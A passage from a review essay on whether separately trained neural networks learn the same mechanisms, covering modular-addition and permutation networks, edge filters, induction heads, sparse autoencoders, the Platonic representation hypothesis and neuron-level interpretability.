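The disc in the clock network is an important correction to Zhong and colleagues, who relied mainly on the network's outputs and gradients, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion from it. In an appendix, they report that a few units in the standard transformers also respond directly to a + b, which is part of the clock method and absent from the disc. The two kinds of transformer still differed strongly in gradient symmetricity, with a statistical distance of 0.78, compared with 0.03 for the locations of the units' peaks. Some of the remaining difference may come from training, since the standard transformers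 had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight penalty.

Treating the disc and the torus as one family also ignores the information lost in the flattening. Each pair of numbers has its own point on the torus, but all exactly opposite pairs share the centre of the disc, which is why the pizza method works poorly on them.

### Matrices for permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A network trained on S5 receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

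Chughtai and colleagues proposed one method for all such groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the method has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to obtain ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is called the trace.

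If c is correct, the last multiplication gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The clock method is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. On a 12-hour clock, the correct answer has a trace of 2, and an answer one hour away has a trace of 2 cos 30°, or about 1.73.

S5 has six basic representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every rearrangement. The simplest is the one-dimensional sign representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Two others have four dimensions, two have five and one has six.

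The researchers examined one S5 network with 128 hidden units in detail and gave four lines of evidence for the method. The traces for the sign representation and one of the four-dimensional representations, called standard, explained 85 per cent of the variance in the network's 120 logits. The same two representations explained practically all of the variance in the embeddings. Of the hidden units, 119 were devoted to the standard representation, 7 to the sign and 2 were always silent, and the researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the units' activity. Removing the standard ρ(ab) from this activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing evenly among 120 answers.

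The evidence for matrix multiplication is the weakest of the four. Only 11 per cent of the variance in the standard units came from ρ(ab), while 77 per cent came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. The ablation shows that the small ρ(ab) component matters, but it does not show how the network computes it.

Chughtai and colleagues then applied the same measurements to seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each. They found the method in all of these networks, which is their evidence for weak universality. Their evidence against strong universality comes partly from 50 further networks trained on S5 with different seeds. Most used two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more or different ones, and none used the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

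The order of learning varied too. The networks learned the sign representation first, but did not learn the rest strictly in order of dimension. Someone who had analyzed one network would therefore know what kind of features to look for in the next, but not which ones it would contain.

### Cosets in the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, the rearrangements of six objects. They concluded that the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets rather than multiplying matrices. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements of five cards that move the card in place 1 to place 2.

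Suppose the network must work out whether two shuffles in a row move the card in place 1 to place 5. They do if the second shuffle fills place 5 from the place where the first shuffle put that card. A single unit can check this by giving places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. From the first shuffle, it receives the value of the place where the card lands. From the second, it receives minus the value of the place from which place 5 is filled. If both are place 2, the inputs are 2 and −2, which cancel. If the card lands in place 2 but the second shuffle fills place 5 from place 4, the inputs are 2 and 2, and the unit fires.

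The unit therefore fires only if the card does not end up in place 5. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and the answers for all of them together identify any rearrangement of five cards. The networks also used other cosets in the same way.

Stander and colleagues found that the inputs to more than 99 per cent of the units clustered by coset, in most cases almost perfectly. Removing the units whose inputs did not cluster did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

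Both methods can produce much the same evidence. Suppose a network scores each answer by the number of cards that answer puts in the correct place. For the standard representation, the trace in the third step of the matrix method is this number minus one. The network's logits would then follow the trace even if the network had never multiplied a matrix. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link. They also could not find lookup tables or matrix multiplication for any representation except the sign.

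They also tested a prediction unique to their account. A coset unit must detect whether its two inputs cancel, and the sign of their total doesn't matter, so an absolute value should work better than ReLU. When they replaced ReLU with an absolute value in the trained networks, accuracy was 100 per cent and the loss fell.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts describe the individual units correctly but leave out how the units work together. In the standard representation, every matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors. The network has at least one unit for each ordered pair of these vectors, so the complete circuit needs at least 25 units.

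This explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the other four-dimensional representation much less often than the standard one, even though both have the same number of dimensions. Its smallest set has ten vectors, compared with five for the standard representation, so it needs at least 100 units. The choice of representation still varies between seeds, but the probabilities are less arbitrary than they first appeared.

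To test the competing accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the correct answer outscores the others. It then checks whether the real network deviates too little from the ideal to erase that margin. A vague explanation leaves larger deviations, so the minimum accuracy it can prove is lower.

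The researchers trained 100 networks on S5, and these were almost perfectly accurate on average. The coset account guaranteed 0 per cent accuracy for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 networks, and checking it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. But it also guaranteed 0 per cent for roughly half of the networks. In many of these, the researchers found specific departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors.

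A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, because the proof takes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open. But the result is a problem for claims of universality based on individual units. Wu and colleagues found units that fitted both earlier accounts in every network they examined, yet they could explain the whole computation in only about half of the networks. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply and got results in the same direction, so passing those interventions is weak support for the coset account.

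### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 11 that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Only 11 is in both sets. Grid modules with different spacings can narrow down a position in a similar way.

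The sets in this example are cosets, and they exist because 12 is divisible by 3 and 4. A prime number such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. For example, when p = 7, a unit's value before ReLU might be cos(2π × 2x/7) for the number x. This value is 1 at x = 0, 0.62 at x = 3 and x = 4, and negative elsewhere, so after ReLU the unit responds only to 0, 3 and 4. A similar unit with frequency 1 responds only to 0, 1 and 6, so the two sets have only 0 in common.

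According to this account, networks use several frequencies to narrow down the answer, and the clock and the pizza are different ways of doing so. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two computer programs that run the same search but differ in how they store the list of places to visit.

The account also says how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are chosen at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever the number of frequencies m satisfies

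m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the number at which addition wraps around. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.95, six frequencies are enough for n = 59, eight for n = 590 and nine for n = 5,900. The number grows with the logarithm of n, whereas using every available frequency would take 29, 295 and 2,950.

McCracken and colleagues tested this in transformers and simpler networks, with values of n that included primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. They also replaced the units in networks with one to four layers with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fit had to include waves in a + b as well as waves in a and b separately.

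Even the logarithmic rule depends on the architecture. It fails for networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which use all the available frequencies. Adding embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### What would make the abstract claim false

McCracken and colleagues' broad account captures something the networks really share, but it also makes them look more alike by leaving out some of their differences.

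The researchers first expected networks to use exact cosets whenever n had suitable divisors. Networks trained with n = 66 did tend to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, alongside others that did not. The researchers then widened the definition to include approximate cosets. Such revisions are normal, but the revised hypothesis needs to rule out some possible results.

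The claim that units respond only to approximate cosets rules out very little. According to an appendix to the paper, all sinusoidal units satisfy it. The definition also allows an approximate coset to be as large as the whole set of numbers. Once researchers have established that the units are sinusoidal, calling their responses approximate cosets interprets the finding without testing it further.

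The account would fail if replacing units with fitted waves destroyed a network's accuracy, because the network would then be computing its answers in some other way. It would also fail if the number of frequencies grew in proportion to n in networks with trainable embeddings. The networks that failed Zhong and colleagues' circularity test would be a good place to look for a counterexample, because researchers know least about how they work.

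McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will learn exact or approximate coset circuits. Their own experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations. Modular addition has very little structure and permutations have a great deal, so testing the conjecture on groups in between, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon, would be more informative than running more experiments on modular addition.

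The table shows how the answer changes with the level of description.

| What researchers compare | Do separately trained networks match? |
|---|---|
| The particular representations used for permutations | Often not, even when only the seed differs |
| The number of frequencies used for addition | Roughly logarithmic in n, except in networks with one hidden layer and no embeddings |
| Clock or pizza | Depends on attention and width, and researchers dispute the distinction |
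| The responses of individual units | Mostly close to waves for addition and constant on cosets for permutations |
| The general strategy of combining several partial tests | Yes, in the networks that researchers have analysed closely |

The best level of description depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The general strategy can explain why a network answers new questions correctly, but it cannot predict what happens when the network is damaged. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, the clock network still answered every question correctly, while the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91 per cent. With only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy was 33 per cent. McCracken and colleagues treat the two networks as examples of the same algorithm, so their description cannot predict this difference.

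### Recurrent networks on cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about recurrent networks trained on simple cognitive tasks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of networks with several common architectures. In one task, the network had to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative, which gives eight possible memories. The other tasks were to produce waves of a requested frequency and to add up one of two signals depending on the context.

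The geometry of the networks' activity varied greatly between architectures, but the underlying structure of fixed points and the transitions between them was often the same in every architecture. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that remains unchanged until new input arrives.

Some of that agreement follows from the task. A network that has to hold any of eight memories for an unlimited time needs at least eight stable states, whatever its architecture. How the networks move between these states is more informative, because the task constrains it less.

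Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found more variation in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*. They compared networks whose units had different nonlinearities, which modellers often treat as a minor detail. The choice of nonlinearity affected the paths of activity, the tuning of single units and the arrangement of fixed points. When they reduced the networks to simpler circuits, they found qualitatively different solutions, which made the networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Modular addition offers no such test, because its 3,481 possible inputs leave no unfamiliar range to try.

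*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares the behaviour, dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, including path integration. More complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different, so the same change counts as evidence for universality in the dynamics and against it in the weights. Larger networks were more alike in behaviour, dynamics and weights.

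## Comparisons across large vision and language models

Researchers could list the possible solutions for modular addition, but nobody can do so for networks trained on photographs or text. For these networks, researchers look for parts that recur across models, then ask whether the data, the architecture or the measuring tool caused the recurrence. Edge filters are the best-supported match with the brain and one of the oldest.

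### Edge filters and the statistics of images

Simple cells, in the primary visual cortex, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described them in cats around 1960. The pattern that excites such a cell is roughly a Gabor function, a wave that fades away from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) cos(2πx/λ)

Here σ sets the size of the patch and λ the width of the stripes. Image-recognition networks learn similar filters. When Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, most of its first-layer filters became oriented stripes or blobs of colour.

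Classification is not necessary for this. In 1996, Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns φᵢ that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. In one version, they minimised

E = ‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ |aᵢ|

where I is the patch and aᵢ is the amount of pattern i. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt patch, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. The patterns became small oriented edges, although the procedure had no labels.

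*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) connects these filters with experiments on model stitching. Lenc and Vedaldi used a small trained layer to join the first layers of one vision network to the later layers of another. If the combined network still works, the two halves have compatible representations. This worked for a network trained on objects and one trained on scenes, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

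The statistics of photographs explain much of this agreement. The correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are, not on where they are in the picture. As in the theory of grid cells, such correlations favour waves that fill the whole patch rather than small edges. Edges arise because waves of many frequencies line up at the boundary of an object. A filter that matches a short piece of boundary responds strongly to a few patches and hardly at all to most, and the second term in the loss rewards this pattern. Scrambling the alignment of the waves removes the edges but leaves the pixel correlations intact.

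This explanation of edge filters is better supported than the one for grid cells, because anyone can measure the statistics in photographs, while recordings do not support the centre-surround target. Edge filters also still appear after large changes to the objective and architecture, but even modest changes to the target could remove the grids. Researchers can see a first-layer filter's shape directly from its weights on pixels, without computing an activity map or a grid score.

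The resemblance between first-layer filters and simple cells may still be partly an artifact. Modellers knew about simple cells long before they trained these networks. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so the filters are local by design and only their orientation is learned. The resemblance is also looser in detail than it appears. In 2002, Dario Ringach measured simple cells in macaques and found many blob-like receptive fields that the standard sparse models did not reproduce well. Even a perfect match would concern only the tuning of single units, and a cortical cell also receives feedback and input from its neighbours, which a first-layer filter does not.

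### A feature found in networks first

The objection that modellers knew what they were looking for does not apply to high-low frequency detectors. These units respond to a boundary with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a sharp object against a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues described them in 2021 in the vision network InceptionV1 and found similar units in other networks. They also traced the circuit, in which fine-detail units on one side and smooth-area units on the other excite each detector, and the opposite arrangement inhibits it.

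Two years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a related property in mouse visual cortex. They trained a model to predict the responses of recorded neurons, used it to design varied images that should each strongly excite a given neuron, and showed those images to the mice. Some neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field but still responded when the texture in the other part was shifted. In photographs that excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to fall where the level of detail changed.

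This is better evidence for a shared function, finding boundaries between textures, than for an identical feature, because the mouse neurons stood out for what they tolerated and the networks' units stood out for the contrast they detected. The experiment also does not show whether the mouse neurons receive the same arrangement of excitation and inhibition. Still, because researchers first described the feature in a network, the resemblance is harder to attribute to tuning the network until it matched the brain.

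### Induction heads and universal neurons

Text has regularities of its own, and one of them is repetition. If a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, "Dalloway" is a good guess for the next word. Transformers learn to exploit this with induction heads. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer:

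1. At each position, the earlier head records which word came just before. The position of "Dalloway" now carries the information "preceded by Mrs".
2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head looks for a position that carries this label.
3. It finds "Dalloway" and raises the probability that this word comes next.

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form in transformers of many sizes, provided they have at least two layers. The heads appeared early in training, during the same short period when the models became much better at using earlier text. Interventions on small models supported a causal link between the two, but the evidence in larger models was mostly correlational.

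Researchers identify induction heads by behaviour, often by giving the model a random sequence twice and checking where each head attends. This definition doesn't specify how many such heads a model has, which layers they occupy or what else they do. Induction heads are therefore better evidence for weak universality, in which models share a principle, than for a fixed circuit that every model contains.

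Individual neurons match less often. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. It correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens (words or word fragments). Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently had a partner in another model that activated on the same inputs.

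Most of these neurons had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some switched off attention heads, some made the model's prediction more or less certain, and others raised or lowered the probability of a particular set of words. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80 per cent stayed universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly raised the loss.

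Models with a low percentage of matched neurons may still compute the same things, because groups of units may match where single units do not, as in Li and colleagues' image classifiers. The low percentage limits what a researcher can infer from one neuron, since a GPT-2 neuron chosen at random probably has no close match in another model.

### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong units to compare. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

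A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate those combinations. It takes a list of activations x from the model, turns it into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original from them:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σᵢ fᵢ

Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is one feature's direction in activation space. The loss is nearly the same as the one Olshausen and Field applied to photographs, but with a model's activations in place of pixels. Some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the last term of the loss and keep only the K largest features.

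Early SAE results seemed to strengthen the case for universality, but the features also depend on the SAE itself. In 2024, Lan and colleagues compared several language models by pairing features whose activations correlated, and found that the paired sets had similar overall arrangements. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of them across seeds. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than ReLU ones.

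Both SAEs were trained on the same network, so none of this disagreement can come from differences between networks. The figure is also a baseline for comparing models. If SAEs from two different models share 30 per cent of their features, this is not evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs from the same model may share no more.

Features that do not recur across training runs seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained sparse autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words.

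Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example in which SAEs recovered the right subspace without agreeing on the features inside it. If the activity varies over a plane, for example, one SAE can describe that plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another with directions at 30° and 120°. The two pairs share no directions but span the same plane, so a researcher would find no match by comparing features and a perfect match by comparing planes.

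### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A feature can recur and make sense to a reader without the network having learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tests this by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. A language model then describes each feature, and the description's score measures how well it predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random transformers.

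A network with random weights still receives real text, and much of the information about which words the text contains survives the random layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can therefore find a feature for "the" or for a digit in a network that can't perform any task. Such features reflect the data and the SAE, so they would recur in any number of models.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, find the same weakness in other methods, including some causal analyses. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found brain regions that seemed to predict emotional situations because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a specific alternative, such as an untrained network, much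 as grid scores were compared with those from filtered noise.

Comparing a trained model's average score with a random network's can hide differences, because the trained model may have features for abstract ideas alongside the many simple word detectors that a random network also yields. If the averages are similar, the score is not evidence of learning, but some of the trained model's features may still be nontrivial.

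### Place-cell-like features that count characters

One result from a large language model closely resembles the brain's code for position. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Anthropic had released the study online in October 2025, on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

To break a line correctly, the model has to track how many characters are already on it. If lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has reached 53, a word that takes 9 characters with its space will not fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up their lengths. This running total resembles path integration in one dimension, with token lengths in place of steps.

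The count lies on a curve in the model's activation space. Each SAE-style feature covers part of the curve and is active only over that range of counts, as a place cell is active only in part of a room. Attention heads then "twist" the curve so that counts close to the line's width stand out. Other features resemble boundary cells, which respond near the edge of an enclosure.

The geometry of the curve is good evidence about the model, but the features' resemblance to place cells depends partly on the method used to extract them. A place cell is a neuron, whereas these features come from a dictionary that must describe each activation with a few active entries. Such a dictionary is likely to divide any smooth curve into overlapping pieces, each of which will look like a place field. The match is therefore better supported for population geometry than for single units.

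*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looks for the same pattern in four other tasks: tracking bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. In two Gemma models and one Qwen model, curves with place-cell-like features appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the current token. When it had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This fits poorly with the result for Claude, whose character count has to accumulate over many tokens. The models also differed, with the twisting for indentation 4 to 10 times as strong in Qwen as in Gemma.

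### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can compare two models without matching their units by checking which items each model places close together. Huh and colleagues used this approach to argue that capable models are converging on one representation, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. They call this representation Platonic, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. An image and its caption are two views of the same scene, so a vision model and a language model that both capture scenes well should place the same scenes close together.

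Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect large models to converge on similar representations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain as training becomes more general. If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Their similarity measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each of n items, they list the k items closest to it in the first model and the k closest in the second. The score is the average share of the two lists that overlaps:

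S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

A vision model and a language model can be compared by counting how many of a photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision model are also neighbours of its caption in the language model. If two of the ten nearest match, that item scores 0.2. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of captioned images. The main test used k = 10 and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, for which chance is about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. In a separate test of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other.

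### Testing convergence against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can make two models look similar. Take centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative measure that uses all the activations at once:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per item and the column averages subtracted. If both had n rows and d columns of independent random numbers, CKA would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is about 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096, even though the activations are unrelated. Real activations are less spread out across dimensions than random numbers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width.

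Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 chances to find a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image had the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search over layers. After many shuffles, they took the score τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded. The calibrated score is

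S_cal = max((S − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

so an observed score of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.125. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a global arrangement. Their statement that the global trend "largely disappears" is fair, although 0.45 is not zero.

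*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. Mutual nearest neighbours is local, but it also ignores distances and uses only which items are related. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances as well. The measure connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. After calibration, it also rose with model size. When the shared links also had to agree in length, the trend flattened both locally and globally.

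The spanning tree is less global than it sounds. The link from each item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. That helps to explain why the local and global scores had a correlation of 0.968. The result on distances is more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|ln(D₁/D₂)| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a 10 per cent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39, and at τ = 0.01 it reduces it almost to zero. The local score kept 39 per cent of its value at the first setting and 6 per cent at the second. Much of that fall is automatic, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so the better evidence is that larger models stopped having a clear advantage.

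Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the number of candidates. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million. With only 1,024, an item's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model can match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same make. Agreement between the two types of model on the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models of the same type stayed stable, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

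However, agreement increased as a multiple of chance, from about 14 times with 1,024 items to about 12,000 times with 15 million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so agreement can be far above chance even when models have converged very little. That is the right standard for the claim that models converge on one representation, but agreement far above chance is still good evidence for the weaker claim that image and text models share broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues accept. They also found that the advantage of better language models levelled off among recent ones.

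Measurement noise can push the score in the other direction. A caption describes a scene incompletely, and language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this and reports that the correction changes the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with model size. A larger model may seem to agree better with vision models partly because it represents those captions more consistently.

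Untrained networks provide another baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA between language models of 0.864 when their weights are random and 0.612 after training. It concludes that training makes models less similar. A simpler explanation is that random networks mostly pass on which words a text contains, so their representations match very closely on that and little else. Under either explanation, a high raw score between trained models is not evidence that training made them more similar.

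### Matching up to a rotation

Some differences between models come only from the coordinates in which their activations are expressed. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Rotating this list and adjusting all the weights that read or write it could change every individual number while leaving the model's outputs the same. Two models trained from different seeds therefore need not end up with the same rotation.

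McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on a small two-layer transformer and on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others. In most layers its explained variance was negative, which means that it rebuilt the activations less accurately than a constant guess at their average. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation R that best aligned the two sets of activations:

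R = argmin ‖A₂O − A₁‖ over all rotations O

After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

McCann concludes that such models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. The evidence for a shared overall geometry is good, but the SAE's recovery is a lenient test of shared features. In the small transformer, the SAE also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same averages and correlations as the activations. Comparing individual features is a stricter test. In Pythia, the correlation between a feature's activity in two copies averaged below 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation therefore accounts for much of the mismatch, but many features still behave differently.

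Another of McCann's results does not fit the account. In the middle layers, about 99 per cent of the features from SAEs trained separately on each copy had a partner pointing in a similar direction, with an average cosine above 0.9. If the copies differ by a random rotation, the best match among some 4,000 features should have a cosine below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and kept some of their starting directions. Training them from different starting weights would show whether this explains the match.

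### Neurons as fixed coordinates

Neurons cannot be rotated this way, because the network applies its nonlinearity to each one separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the pair before applying ReLU instead gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Two models can have the same neurons in a different order, but a rotation would change the computation. If neurons are meaningful units, researchers can use them as coordinates instead of fitting their own.

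The case that individual neurons are meaningful became stronger in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the superposition account that *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, had helped to establish. It counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles", and in preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these poles had one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

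*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Qwen model more formally and found that silencing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest, so explanations of single predictions may get longer as models grow.

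Anthropic researchers reached a similar view in November by looking at what neurons add to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", because the software is called John the Ripper.

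None of these results shows that separately trained models have the same neurons, since a neuron can have one clear function that no neuron in another model shares. But the results do suggest that the GPT-2 comparison by Gurnee and colleagues could have missed some matches, because it paired neurons by when they were active. Two neurons that add "John" in different contexts would not correlate, even though they make the same contribution.

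Differences in network size could hide further matches. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small networks had one neuron for cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. A one-to-one test would find no good match for the general car neuron in a larger network, but a test that compared it with the whole group of car neurons probably would.

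## What evidence justifies extending a finding to other models

Understanding a mechanism in one model doesn't establish that another model has it, or that the training task explains it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two gaps in reasoning from a trained network to the brain, and both also affect reasoning from one AI model to another.

### Two gaps in the reasoning

Different loss functions can have the same solution, so a network and a brain may both contain grid cells while solving different problems. For example, an autoencoder developed hexagonal maps without path-integrating. Similarly, two language models could share a feature because their training texts have the same regularities, rather than because of the ability to which a researcher attributes it.

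One loss can also have many solutions, so knowing exactly what the brain optimises would not be enough to work out the tuning of its neurons. Training might settle on one solution and evolution on another. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the brain's solution depends on energy, the number of neurons, how the code is later used and the accidents of evolution, while a network's solution depends on its loss and the path that training happens to take. They expect single units to match only when the demands of the task overwhelm everything else.

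Researchers should test whether a task explains a feature by changing the task and seeing whether the feature disappears. If they want to know whether the task guarantees the feature, they should keep the task the same and change everything else to see whether the feature remains.

### Whether a network has only one explanation

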